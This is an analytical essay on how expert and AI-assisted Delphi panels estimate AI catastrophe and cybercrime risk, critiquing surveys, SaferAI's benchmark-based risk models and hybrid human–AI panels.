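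The categories also overlap. Suppose a weakly regulated company, rushing to beat its rivals, releases a model that can help design a virus, and a terrorist uses the model to kill two million people. This event could count under competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers say that help in making a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both of the last two categories.

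Overlap between catastrophes can lower the chance of at least one, but not below the chance of the most likely one. For the panelists who rated dangerous capabilities, the average chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5% if their answers are coherent. Independent catastrophes fall between full overlap and no overlap. Four of them, each with a 15% chance, would give a 48% chance of at least one. The published figures are consistent with all of these totals, so the study needed another question about the chance of any catastrophe at all.

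This weakens one of the researchers' own arguments. In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's press release, co-author Neil Thompson says it is "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe in so many areas, and that regulators in aviation or nuclear power would find such risks intolerable. Even one 10% risk would be a good reason to worry, but 18 of them aren't 18 times as bad if many describe the same event. For example, dividing cyberattacks into three categories could have increased the count without adding any danger.

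### Were worried experts more likely to take part?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more worried than other experts. Letting panelists choose their subjects may add to this bias, because someone who thinks AI-designed viruses are a serious threat is more likely to study them.

The low response rate could have caused a large bias. If the fifth of invited experts who answered gave an average of 21.5% for some risk, and the others would have given 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 8%, below the study's 10% threshold. The 5% is hypothetical, and the people who didn't reply may simply have been busy. The bootstrap intervals can't correct for any such bias, since they are based only on the people who answered.

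Many of the panelists are also among the paper's 188 authors. Authorship may have made them more willing to finish a long survey. The researchers say that only people without competing interests worked on the design and analysis. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Two of the bank's staff were on the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, but two people could hardly have changed the averages.

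Another problem is that the panelists, though specialists in AI risk, have no record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page about the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes them less carefully, saying that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

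The paper also calls its results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a very loose test, since 2% and 20% are an order of magnitude apart and a government would probably respond quite differently to them.

### Who is vulnerable, and who is responsible?

The panel also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 for their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. AI users and members of the public affected by AI received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Providers of data and computing power mostly received 2. Experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with medians of 4 or 5 for most risks.

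The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Hospitals and other health services scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

For these ratings, consensus meant that at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and that most were on the median. The paper's methods section sets the threshold for "most" at more than 60%, while its supplement sets it at more than 50%. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where a group's median vulnerability rating was 5, compared with 14% where it was 3. Part of that difference may come from the rule. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the panel chose 5, which nearly meets the second condition, whereas a median of 3 doesn't mean that half the panel chose 3.

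Some panelists disagreed strongly about responsibility. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were blamed for stabbings, they would sell blunt knives. Another compared regulators to judges, who aren't responsible for the crimes they try. The survey's definition of responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm. A regulator might score 5 for duty and 1 for causing the harm, so a single rating doesn't show what the panel wants regulators to do. Very few panelists came from the companies and governments that received the highest responsibility ratings.

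The MIT AI Risk Initiative says experts point to three implications: stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. But Saeri and colleagues write that they didn't ask the experts which measures would work or how much those measures would cost. The three implications are mostly the researchers' own conclusions, though many panelists would probably agree.

### Why the Persuasion Tournament's 3% is a different number

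IDM mentions the study alongside the Persuasion Tournament's estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century. A reader might conclude that experts have become seven times more worried since 2022. However, the two numbers measure different things:

| | Persuasion Tournament | 272-expert study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm |
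| Deadline | 2100 | 2030 |
| Condition | None | No new measures against AI risks |
| Number reported | Median | Mean |

The same person could, without contradiction, expect AI-assisted crime to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 and think that extinction is very unlikely.

Saeri and colleagues offer a closer comparison with earlier forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The deadline is the same, but the tournaments' definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, 800 times as many as the expert study's. It makes sense that a disaster that deadly would be much less likely, but nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the people who answered. Researchers would have to ask both groups about the same number of deaths by the same date to find out.

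## How do expert panels turn AI test scores into risk estimates?

The 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophe directly, so readers can't see which facts about AI they based their estimates on. Some other studies start with a fact anyone can check, an AI model's score on a standard test, and ask experts how much harm a model with that score could do. The answers depend heavily on who is on the panel. In a 2025 study, two small panels' estimates for the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

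A test score alone isn't enough to estimate risk. If a model solves 60% of the problems in a computer-security contest, we still don't know how many criminals would use it, how often their victims' defences would hold or how much a successful attack would cost. AI companies' safety policies still rely mostly on capabilities. When a model does well enough on certain tests, the company adds certain precautions. Without an estimate of the harm, nobody can tell whether those precautions are sufficient.

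*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts don't agree on what qualifies.

### Splitting a risk into steps

One possible method is to split a risk into parts that experts can estimate one at a time, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published by the French non-profit SaferAI. They start with a scenario, which specifies the attacker, the target and the general means of attack. Cybersecurity alone has hundreds of combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, common in the past and likely to change with AI.

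They then break the scenario's expected yearly damage into four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success can be split further by stage, because an attack fails if any necessary stage fails. For three necessary stages, it is the chance of completing the first, times the chance of completing the second given the first, times the chance of completing the third given the first two.

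Next, the researchers use crime statistics and past cases to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested.

The fourth step is to choose an indicator of AI capability, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). It should be relevant to the factor and respected by other researchers, and the best models should still score well below full marks. The researchers must also be able to rank its tasks by difficulty, because they use single tasks to represent levels of ability. Experts imagine a model that solves a given task, and everything easier, more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder. They then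 estimate each factor, assuming that attackers have full access to that model.

Experts turn AI test scores into risk estimates using the IDEA protocol, in which they make private estimates before and after a discussion. For each factor at each level, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

In the last step, a computer fits a distribution to each answer and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, the technique Gerlich used for unemployment. In each run, it picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. Many runs produce a range of possible yearly damage, which allows statements such as "a 90% chance of more than $1 billion". Unlike Gerlich, SaferAI has published its formula and its experts' individual estimates, so a critic can identify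 which estimate seems wrong.

SaferAI took the idea from nuclear safety. According to its summary of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the first American study to calculate reactor risks this way met fierce criticism in 1975, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events that same year. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has taken a related approach to bioterrorism. Its *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into risk estimates using past cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events.

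### How small changes compound

Here is an invented example with three factors, in which AI raises each by 30%:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 5.2% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $43.9 million |

The damage more than doubles, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2.

Disagreements between panels also compound when the factors are multiplied. If a second panel thinks AI raises each factor by only 10%, it expects damage of $26.6 million. The first panel's estimate for each factor is 18% higher than the second's, which makes its damage estimate 65% higher.

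With more factors, the accuracy of the final estimate depends heavily on whether errors cancel. Suppose an expert is typically off by a factor of 1.2 on each of ten factors that are multiplied together. If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8 (1.2 to the power √10). If the expert's figure is 1.2 times too high on all ten, the product is about 6.2 times too high (1.2 to the power 10). Someone who believes AI is very useful to criminals may well lean the same way on every factor.

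The factors may also rise together. Suppose AI is equally likely to add nothing to any of the three factors or 60% to all of them. Each still rises by 30% on average, but the expected damage is the average of $20 million and $81.9 million, or about $51 million, instead of the $43.9 million expected if the factors varied independently. SaferAI partly accounts for this by drawing all the factors in each simulation run from the same expert. It otherwise treats them as independent, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

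### Two panels, one set of questions

SaferAI had first tried the approach on a single factor. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group attacking a large company was to succeed in making and using malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI, and all the experts received this figure as a baseline.

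The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from security contests. The researchers chose five tasks and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had taken, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one an AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and answer, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

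Of the 20 experts invited, nine took part in the online workshop, in two separate groups. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers removed the answers of two others who had misread the question. That left four people in group A and three in group B for the first two tasks, and three and two for the rest. These are the averages of their final estimates:

| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
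|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which reuses these data, reports an average gap of 16.6 points between the groups. The groups nearly agreed on the easiest task but differed widely on the hardest. Group A thought a model able to solve the hardest task would almost triple the criminals' chance of success, while group B thought it would raise that chance by about half.

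The groups couldn't hear each other, but each had a sensible reason for its view. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued instead that contest problems are neater and more isolated than real operations, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. More contest scores wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the groups interpreted such scores differently.

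Discussion narrowed the range of answers within each group but not the gap between the groups. On the fourth task, group A's answers ran from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two members went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Anyone who saw only one of the groups could easily have mistaken its agreement for accuracy, the error Dalkey warned against in his almanac experiments.

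The groups were tiny, so the gap may partly reflect who was in each. An unclear question may also have contributed, since participants asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimates from one task to the next because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

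### Nine experts and fifty estimates each

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applied the full method to nine scenarios. Human experts provided estimates for only one, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. Language models produced the estimates for the other eight.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. In each round, each specialist estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses, or 200 numbers including ranges and confidence levels. Superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

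The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Their probability estimates were closer together, and the spread stayed about the same regardless of task difficulty. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart the estimates can be. If one expert expects twice as many attackers as another and they agree on everything else, the first expects twice the total damage.

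The experts also differed in how well the width of their ranges matched their disagreement with the group. An expert whose estimates are far from everyone else's would normally be expected to give wide ranges. The researchers measured this with the rank correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's mean. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, averaging 0.38. A low score suggests that "highest plausible value" meant different things to different people, but it doesn't prove overconfidence, because a lone dissenter may have good reason to be sure.

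Two sets of answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was a third of its baseline value, and another expert gave the same estimate at all five levels of a quantity. Mistakes like these matter on a panel of nine. If one factor is cut to a third and the others stay the same, that expert's total also falls to a third.

A few very costly outcomes pulled the mean simulated damage above the 75th percentile of the results. The technical report compares mean damage, whereas SaferAI's summary charts the median, so a reader could mistake the difference for a change in the estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

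### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic called Fabien doubted that splitting the risk into parts makes the total more accurate. Fabien would rather show specialists everything known about a model and ask them for the median yearly damage. An expert who estimates the total can consider that attacks might multiply once they became profitable, companies might spend more on defence as their losses grew, and governments might step in. SaferAI's formula leaves out these possibilities. Fabien also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but still disagree about the total, the formula merely hides their disagreement.

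SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and cited older research in which splitting a question produced better estimates. With a broad question, each expert may also imagine a different scenario. But SaferAI conceded that recombining the answers might lose whatever the narrow questions gain, and it hasn't yet compared the two approaches. It said the biggest drawback was probably that its models are static, because a single figure for attempts per attacker doesn't capture how attackers might change their behaviour after a first attack.

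GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to what Fabien wants. Its respondents estimated total damage assuming that AI had given many moderately skilled attackers the abilities of elite ones. This assumption roughly tripled their median probability that at least one attack by self-spreading software would cost $10 billion or more in 2026, and it raised their median expected yearly damage two- to fivefold. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the estimates highly uncertain.

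Fabien's objection is strong when applied to the total damage estimate, because a formula that ignores how attackers and defenders react could be badly wrong even if every input is right. But narrow questions are more useful for finding out why people disagree. If SaferAI's two groups had estimated only total damage, they might never have discovered that they disagreed about whether contest tasks resemble real attacks.

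### What the gap means for thresholds

SaferAI hopes that regulators will eventually set limits in terms of expected harm. Which models such a limit covers could depend as much on the choice of panel as on the limit itself. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that gave the criminals in the pilot study a better than 35% chance of success. Under group A's estimates, the rule would apply once a model could solve the 42-minute task, but under group B's, only once it could solve the five-and-a-half-hour task. If the limit were 50%, the rule would apply from the fourth task under group A's estimates and never under group B's.

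Averaging the groups doesn't solve the problem. The five final answers on the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. Their mean is 58%, which is more than ten points from anyone's answer. Their median is 70%, but it would have been 54% if the member of group B who left early had stayed and also answered 38%.

A regulator could instead commission several independent panels and publish each result separately. It could then act as soon as one panel's risk estimate crossed the limit, which would cause more false alarms, or wait until most of the panels' estimates did. It could also fund research on the point in dispute. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI. Such a study would test group B's belief that success in contests carries over poorly to real work.

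Thresholds expressed in money add another uncertainty, because the baseline is known only roughly. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts current damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise from $500 billion would add $100 billion, enough to reach the thresholds that some AI companies have named. The same rise would add only $20 billion at the low end of the interval and $200 billion at the high end. Two regulators who agreed on the percentage by which AI increases cybercrime could therefore still disagree about whether the increase had reached a threshold.

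### Specialists or trained forecasters?

SaferAI has used both forecasters and specialists. In the pilot, professional forecasters supplied the baseline and specialists estimated the effect of AI. In the ransomware study, specialists made the estimates and superforecasters questioned the specialists' reasoning.

Even specialists found it hard to judge what a solved task shows about a model, though they should be better at it than non-specialists. One member of group A called a task impressive but admitted not understanding every stage of it. Another suspected that a weakness in one programming language had made a task look harder than it was. People who work with probabilities every day might be less likely to make the kind of mistakes that seem to appear in the ransomware study.

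In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. That matters less here because the question already assumes that a model has reached a certain level. Forecasters would still have to learn enough about security, probably from the specialists, to know what that level implies.

None of these studies had specialists and forecasters answer the same questions separately, so the division of labour in the ransomware study is a reasonable but untested guess. Organisers could test it by borrowing from Cooke's classical model and asking both groups questions that will soon have answers, such as how many ransomware attacks a government agency will record next quarter. SaferAI hasn't yet checked its estimates against real incidents.

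### How long does a mapping last?

An estimate tied to a benchmark is useful only while models' scores on it are still rising. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55%. Nine forecasters answering the Metaculus question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* predicted 82.6%. This forecast comes from only a few people, but it suggests that they expected little room for improvement to remain within weeks of the ransomware study's publication.

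Once models can reliably solve the hardest task on the list, the mapping gives the same estimate for every later model, however much more capable. In the pilot, that estimate would be 72% or 38%, depending on the group. Researchers could extend the curve, but they would be adding estimates that no expert had given.

Researchers can switch to a harder benchmark. The ransomware study also used BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. The best system had scored 12.5% on it. But experts give their estimates for particular tasks, so a new benchmark needs a new set of estimates. Murray and colleagues say that a single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

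A mapping can also go out of date while the benchmark is still hard. The experts assumed that a model able to solve a difficult contest task would have similarly strong abilities in other areas. If developers later train models on similar tasks, a new model may earn the same score with narrower abilities, making the old estimate too high. The estimate will be too low if criminals get better at using AI. The panel could check for these changes by answering a few of the old questions again each year, with the same tasks and an updated baseline.

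## How can AI help to run a panel of human experts?

AI can help at almost every stage of a Delphi study, from drafting the questions to illustrating the results. In a controlled trial published in July 2026, experts came to agree about as often with statements revised by a language model as with statements revised by people. But none of the main trials has tested whether AI assistance makes a human panel's forecasts more accurate.

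Most of the evidence also comes from other fields, including AI-assisted panels on medicines, sleep, sports training, offices and flooding. The nearest example from AI is the study of 272 experts, in which an AI system wrote at least some of the summaries that panelists read between rounds. That study had no comparison group without AI summaries, so we can't tell whether they helped. Results from the other fields may not carry over well to AI forecasts, because a panel on insomnia can draw on decades of clinical research that has no equivalent for AGI.

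### Drafting questions and preparing evidence

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes a design in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supports a human facilitator and a small panel of senior experts. For a panel on endurance running, the facilitator and Gemini drew up 143 statements to rate, and every panelist had to give a written reason for every rating. AI makes it very easy to add another question, but the experts still have to answer it. Sackman answered a long questionnaire at 19 seconds per item and had no confidence in his answers.

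A language model that drafts questions from published work may also miss issues that nobody has written about. The running questionnaire had 36 spaces where panelists could add and rate alternatives, which partly addressed this problem. People still have to decide which questions matter and what would count as an outcome. A model may be more useful for finding faults in a draft. For example, it might have flagged that the 272-expert study's severity scale had no level for a loss of $50 billion.

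AI can also prepare the evidence that panelists read before they answer. In Speed and Metwally's design, the facilitator chooses a set of trusted, mostly public sources and checks anything Gemini produces from them before the panel sees it. This makes invented references less likely, but the facilitator's choice of sources largely determines what the panel reads. That is a bigger problem when the panel is forecasting AI, because companies keep much of the evidence about next year's models private and published results go out of date within months.

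A shared briefing can also make the experts' errors more alike. In the earlier example of ten unbiased experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the panel's average was 0.37s². If the briefing raises the correlation to 0.5, the variance becomes s²(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 0.55s². The briefing would have to reduce each expert's error variance by about a third to offset this. A good briefing may well do that, especially for people who knew little about the question. Organisers could measure how far the briefing moved the panel by collecting a private estimate from each expert before and after they read it.

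### Checking and summarising answers

Some panelists misread questions, as two experts did in SaferAI's pilot, and a program could catch this while they fill in the form. Speed and Metwally found that some less experienced participants gave a statement a high score and then wrote a reason that contradicted the score. A language model could compare each answer with the reason given and prompt the panelist to confirm the answer.

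The panelist should still decide the answer. If the model queries answers because they are unusual, only the dissenters have to defend their answers, and some will change their estimates to avoid the trouble. In Helmer's procedure, outliers were also asked for their reasons, but only after they had submitted an answer. If a model questions them before that, the panel may never learn that anyone disagreed.

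Summarising the rationales gives an AI system more influence over the result. Suppose 40 experts forecast how much computing power AI companies will have in 2030. Thirty-nine write about investment and chip supply. The other works for an electricity grid operator, and writes that new data centres in her region wait seven years for a connection. A model asked to summarise the main themes could easily leave this out, because only one person mentioned it. The other 39 then revise their estimates without knowing about it. She may assume that they read her argument and weren't convinced, and move towards the median herself. The panel's estimates end up closer together, but the summary has left out what may have been its best argument.

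When panelists see only the summary, a fact it omits can't correct an error they share. Human facilitators can also leave facts out, and Speed and Metwally acknowledge that facilitators' framing affects how panelists see one another's views. But a facilitator who knows the subject may recognise an important objection even if only one person raises it.

The facilitator can tell the model to list every distinct argument and how many people made it. The facilitator can then check the list against the original comments, and panelists can check that their own reasons appear. The organisers can also let everyone read the original comments, as the 272-expert study did. Forty comments of 50 words each come to 2,000 words, so a panel of that size may barely need a summary.

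### Revising statements

Many medical Delphi panels vote on statements instead of estimating numbers. If too few panelists agree with a statement, the facilitator reads the panel's comments, rewrites the statement and holds another vote. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello et al., 2026) tested whether a language model could do the rewriting.

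The study randomly assigned 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives to two groups of 25. Both groups rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, which include messenger RNA vaccines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the group agreed or strongly agreed with it. People rewrote the failed statements for one group, and an AI system rewrote them for the other. Panelists knew that the study was comparing the two methods, but not which group they were in.

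The AI system first searched the panelists' comments for references they suggested, and summarised the supporting documents. It then searched a fixed library for relevant passages, weighting similarity of meaning at 70% and matching words at 30%. A language model used these passages, the original statement, the level of agreement and the comments to write a new version of the statement. It explained each change and linked it to a comment or a document. Two researchers who had helped develop the original statements checked the references, summaries and new wording, and could edit a revision or ask for another attempt.

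| | Revised by people | Revised by AI and checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the first round | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Needed revision | 8 | 15 |
| Passed in the second round | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Net gain out of those revised | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

By Nello and colleagues' own totals, the AI group and the other group rescued nearly the same proportion of their failed statements, although the paper concludes that the AI system rescued a greater proportion. The AI group gained 11 statements and the other group six, but the AI group had almost twice as many to rescue.

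The groups differed by seven statements in the first round, before any revision, even though they had read the same text and participants had been randomly assigned. The difference at the end was only two statements, so the trial can't show whether people or AI revised slightly better. One group may have contained more people who were hard to please. The trial also had no group that voted again on the original wording, so some of the improvement may have come from asking twice.

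Some of the detailed results depend on very few answers. Support for one statement about safety monitoring rose from seven of 16 votes to 12 of 16 (exactly 75%) after the AI revision, and the statement would have failed with one vote fewer. Nello and colleagues also report that the system never missed a request for a new reference or raised a false alarm, but only one panelist made such a request.

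A facilitator can also win agreement by making a statement vaguer. Hardly anyone would object to "regulators should monitor safety appropriately", for example. The trial measured how many statements passed and how highly panelists rated them, but neither figure would show whether the wording had become less precise. The system's revisions needed only four small edits, three of which removed a sentence beginning with "However". Those sentences may have been padding or may have contained exceptions that some experts cared about.

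Rewriting statements is riskier in a forecasting study. Suppose a panel rejects the statement that robots will wash the dishes in most homes by 2035, and the facilitator changes it to say that robots will help with some housework by then. Agreement will rise, but the panel will have made a different and much less useful forecast.

AI revision would probably suit recommendations on AI policy better than forecasting questions, since the recommendations resemble the medical statements. It could also remove ambiguities from a forecasting question before the first round. Once experts have given their first estimates, a person has to decide whether any new wording changes the question's meaning.

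### ChatGPT as an extra panelist

*Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* (Mueller, Thoring and colleagues, 2024), an early test of hybrid panels, used a 2021 Delphi study in which 20 experts had rated the likelihood of 23 scenarios about the office of the future. In one scenario, employees held meetings in self-driving cars on the way to work. In 2023 the researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to rate the same scenarios 20 times, each time as an expert in the field of one of the original panelists.

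ChatGPT's average ratings correlated at 0.64 with the human averages, and the two were on the same side of neutral for 18 of the 23 scenarios. But ChatGPT's averages were about twice as far from neutral, and it answered "very unlikely" only once in 420 ratings, while the human experts had given that answer 41 times. Adding more detail about the study to the prompt lowered the correlation to 0.45.

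Mueller and colleagues also tried to copy particular experts by giving ChatGPT their names, jobs and experience. The copies agreed with their experts only slightly more often than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They concluded that AI could add perspectives to a panel but couldn't replace individual experts.

Even adding the simulated experts to the human panel, rather than replacing it, would have made the panel look more united than it was. For a typical scenario, the standard deviation was 1.13 points among the human ratings and 0.47 among ChatGPT's. If both groups had the same average, pooling them would give a standard deviation of √((1.13² + 0.47²)/2), or about 0.87. This is nearly a quarter lower than the human figure, though no human expert would have changed their mind. A hybrid panel should therefore report human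 and AI answers separately.

ChatGPT's comments were more useful for generating ideas. It gave a reason every time, while the human experts gave one only about a quarter of the time. The human comments were shorter but more likely to question a scenario's assumptions. ChatGPT also wrote 30 variations on ten of the scenarios, and two researchers both rated eight of the variations as innovative.

These figures are weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer than GPT-4. Mueller and colleagues also didn't show ChatGPT's ratings to the human panel, so they couldn't tell whether an AI opinion would improve the experts' estimates or just pull them towards it.

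Researchers have since tried more active roles for AI. Nello and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Perez Gálvez and co-authors in which panels of language models and human experts could reach agreement faster. In another experiment, Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles had language models guide a chat towards agreement by clarifying, summarising and suggesting compromises. GPT-4 produced proposals more quickly than earlier models. Speed is a doubtful advantage in forecasting, since Dalkey's panels already converged too much. Bertolotti and Mari's *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) applied an AI-run Delphi to the future of AI, but language models supplied all the answers.

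### Six senior experts and Gemini

Speed and Metwally argue that if AI searches and summarises the literature, a panel of about six senior experts is enough. The experts rate each statement and explain why. Gemini answers the same questions separately, as a benchmark based on published evidence. The facilitator then compares the scores and the reasons and asks for clarification where they are inconsistent.

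Speed and Metwally first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published sources on subjects such as concussion and high blood pressure, using only evidence that predated each one. It fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions, or 95%, although elsewhere the paper gives the result as 84% of 32 items. All six sources were published before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model may have learned their conclusions in training, and limiting the documents it could consult wouldn't have removed that knowledge.

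Next, six sleep specialists and Gemini answered 20 questions from one of those sources, a Canadian Delphi study of insomnia. Gemini's answer was in the same category (agree, neutral or disagree) as the majority's on 19 questions, or 95%. This second 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions were easy. If most of the specialists agreed with 18 of the 20 statements, a program that always answered "agree" would score 90%.

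The one mismatch concerned a newer class of sleeping drugs. The specialists had mixed views on these drugs because long-term data were lacking, but Gemini endorsed them without reservation based on short-term results. This question is more informative than the other 19 because most long-range questions about AI are more like it.

Speed and Metwally then set up two panels of six on fitness training. The panel on endurance running reached consensus on 132 of 143 statements (92%), and the panel on strength training appears to have reached it on all 159. These figures depend on a broad definition of consensus. Only 60 of the 159 strength-training statements had "strong" consensus, which required at least 75% agreement and shared reasons. Another 94 had "conditional" consensus, meaning that scores varied but the facilitator judged the reasons compatible.

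This makes sense when one coach is thinking of beginners and another of experienced athletes, since both may be right, but it could mislead in a forecast. One expert might expect AGI by 2035 provided that the supply of chips keeps growing, while another doesn't expect it because the supply won't grow fast enough. Both think the outcome depends on chip supply, but a facilitator who recorded this as consensus would hide their disagreement about what will happen.

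The study can't show how much Gemini contributed, because no similar panel worked without it. The experts also answered only once, so these weren't Delphi studies in the usual sense. One facilitator prepared the questions, prompted Gemini, classified everyone's reasons and judged whether Gemini's answers matched the panel's. Google funded the work and employed both researchers. Speed and Metwally recommend repeating the tests with several facilitators. An easy first step would be to have a second person classify the existing answers without seeing the first person's decisions.

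They also warn against adding less experienced people to a panel, because only 38% of the reasons such participants gave in the strength-training study matched the senior experts' reasoning. This assumes that the senior experts' reasoning is correct. Specialists have made large errors in AI forecasting, so disagreement with them is a weak reason for leaving other people out.

### Turning answers into pictures

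AI can also be used after the experts have finished. In a real-time spatial Delphi, panelists answer by placing points on a shared map. Calleo, Di Zio and Pilla (2023), in *Combining real-time spatial Delphi judgments and artificial intelligence*, asked 26 experts which parts of Dublin would be most at risk from flooding, erosion and extreme events in 2050. Their website drew the smallest circle that was centred on one of the points and contained half of them, and updated it as answers came in. The circle serves the same purpose as the interquartile range. If it shrank from its initial 50 square kilometres to five, it would cover about 4% of the city.

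The researchers then put the locations and comments from inside the circle into Adobe Firefly, a program that generates pictures from text, to show what the damage might look like. The picture leaves out views from outside the circle. Suppose 13 experts place their points near the port, and the other 13 place theirs along a river several kilometres away. The circle would cover whichever cluster was tighter, and the picture would present half the panel's view as if it were everyone's.

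*Exploring hybrid models for identifying locations for active mobility pathways* proposes a similar sequence for cycling and walking routes, in which AI alters photographs of possible sites after the panel has answered. Calleo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Real-Time Spatial Delphi*, added a language model in a study of Cork, Galway and Limerick. Their system produced images and also turned the experts' judgments into draft policy recommendations for people to evaluate. They wanted to reach non-experts, who may find the maps and statistics too technical.

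Because the AI work comes after the last estimate, it can't affect the experts' answers, but it can mislead readers about what the experts said. A picture of a flooded street has to show some depth of water, even if nobody on the panel estimated one. Similarly, a picture of an office run entirely by AI couldn't show that the panel gave this outcome only a 20% chance. The organisers could reduce the risk by showing the experts each picture and draft policy before publication and asking what they would correct.

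## Can language models replace the experts?

Some researchers have replaced the human experts with simulated panels, in which language models play every panelist and usually the facilitator. These panels have predicted AI systems' scores on computer-security tests to within about five percentage points, and their probability estimates are often close to those of human experts. They are much less reliable on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers. Depending on the model, their answers have ranged from 70% below the human figure to nearly six times that figure. No test so far has shown whether a simulated panel can forecast AI's development years ahead.

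### From question to estimate

Lorenz and Fritz write the procedure in *Scalable Delphi* as one formula:

q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | The quantity to estimate, such as the chance that an attack succeeds |
| E | The evidence, which is the same for every panelist |
| πⱼ | The persona of panelist number j |
| F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ | The facilitator's summary of the previous round |
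| M | The language model |
| q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ | Panelist j's estimate in round r |

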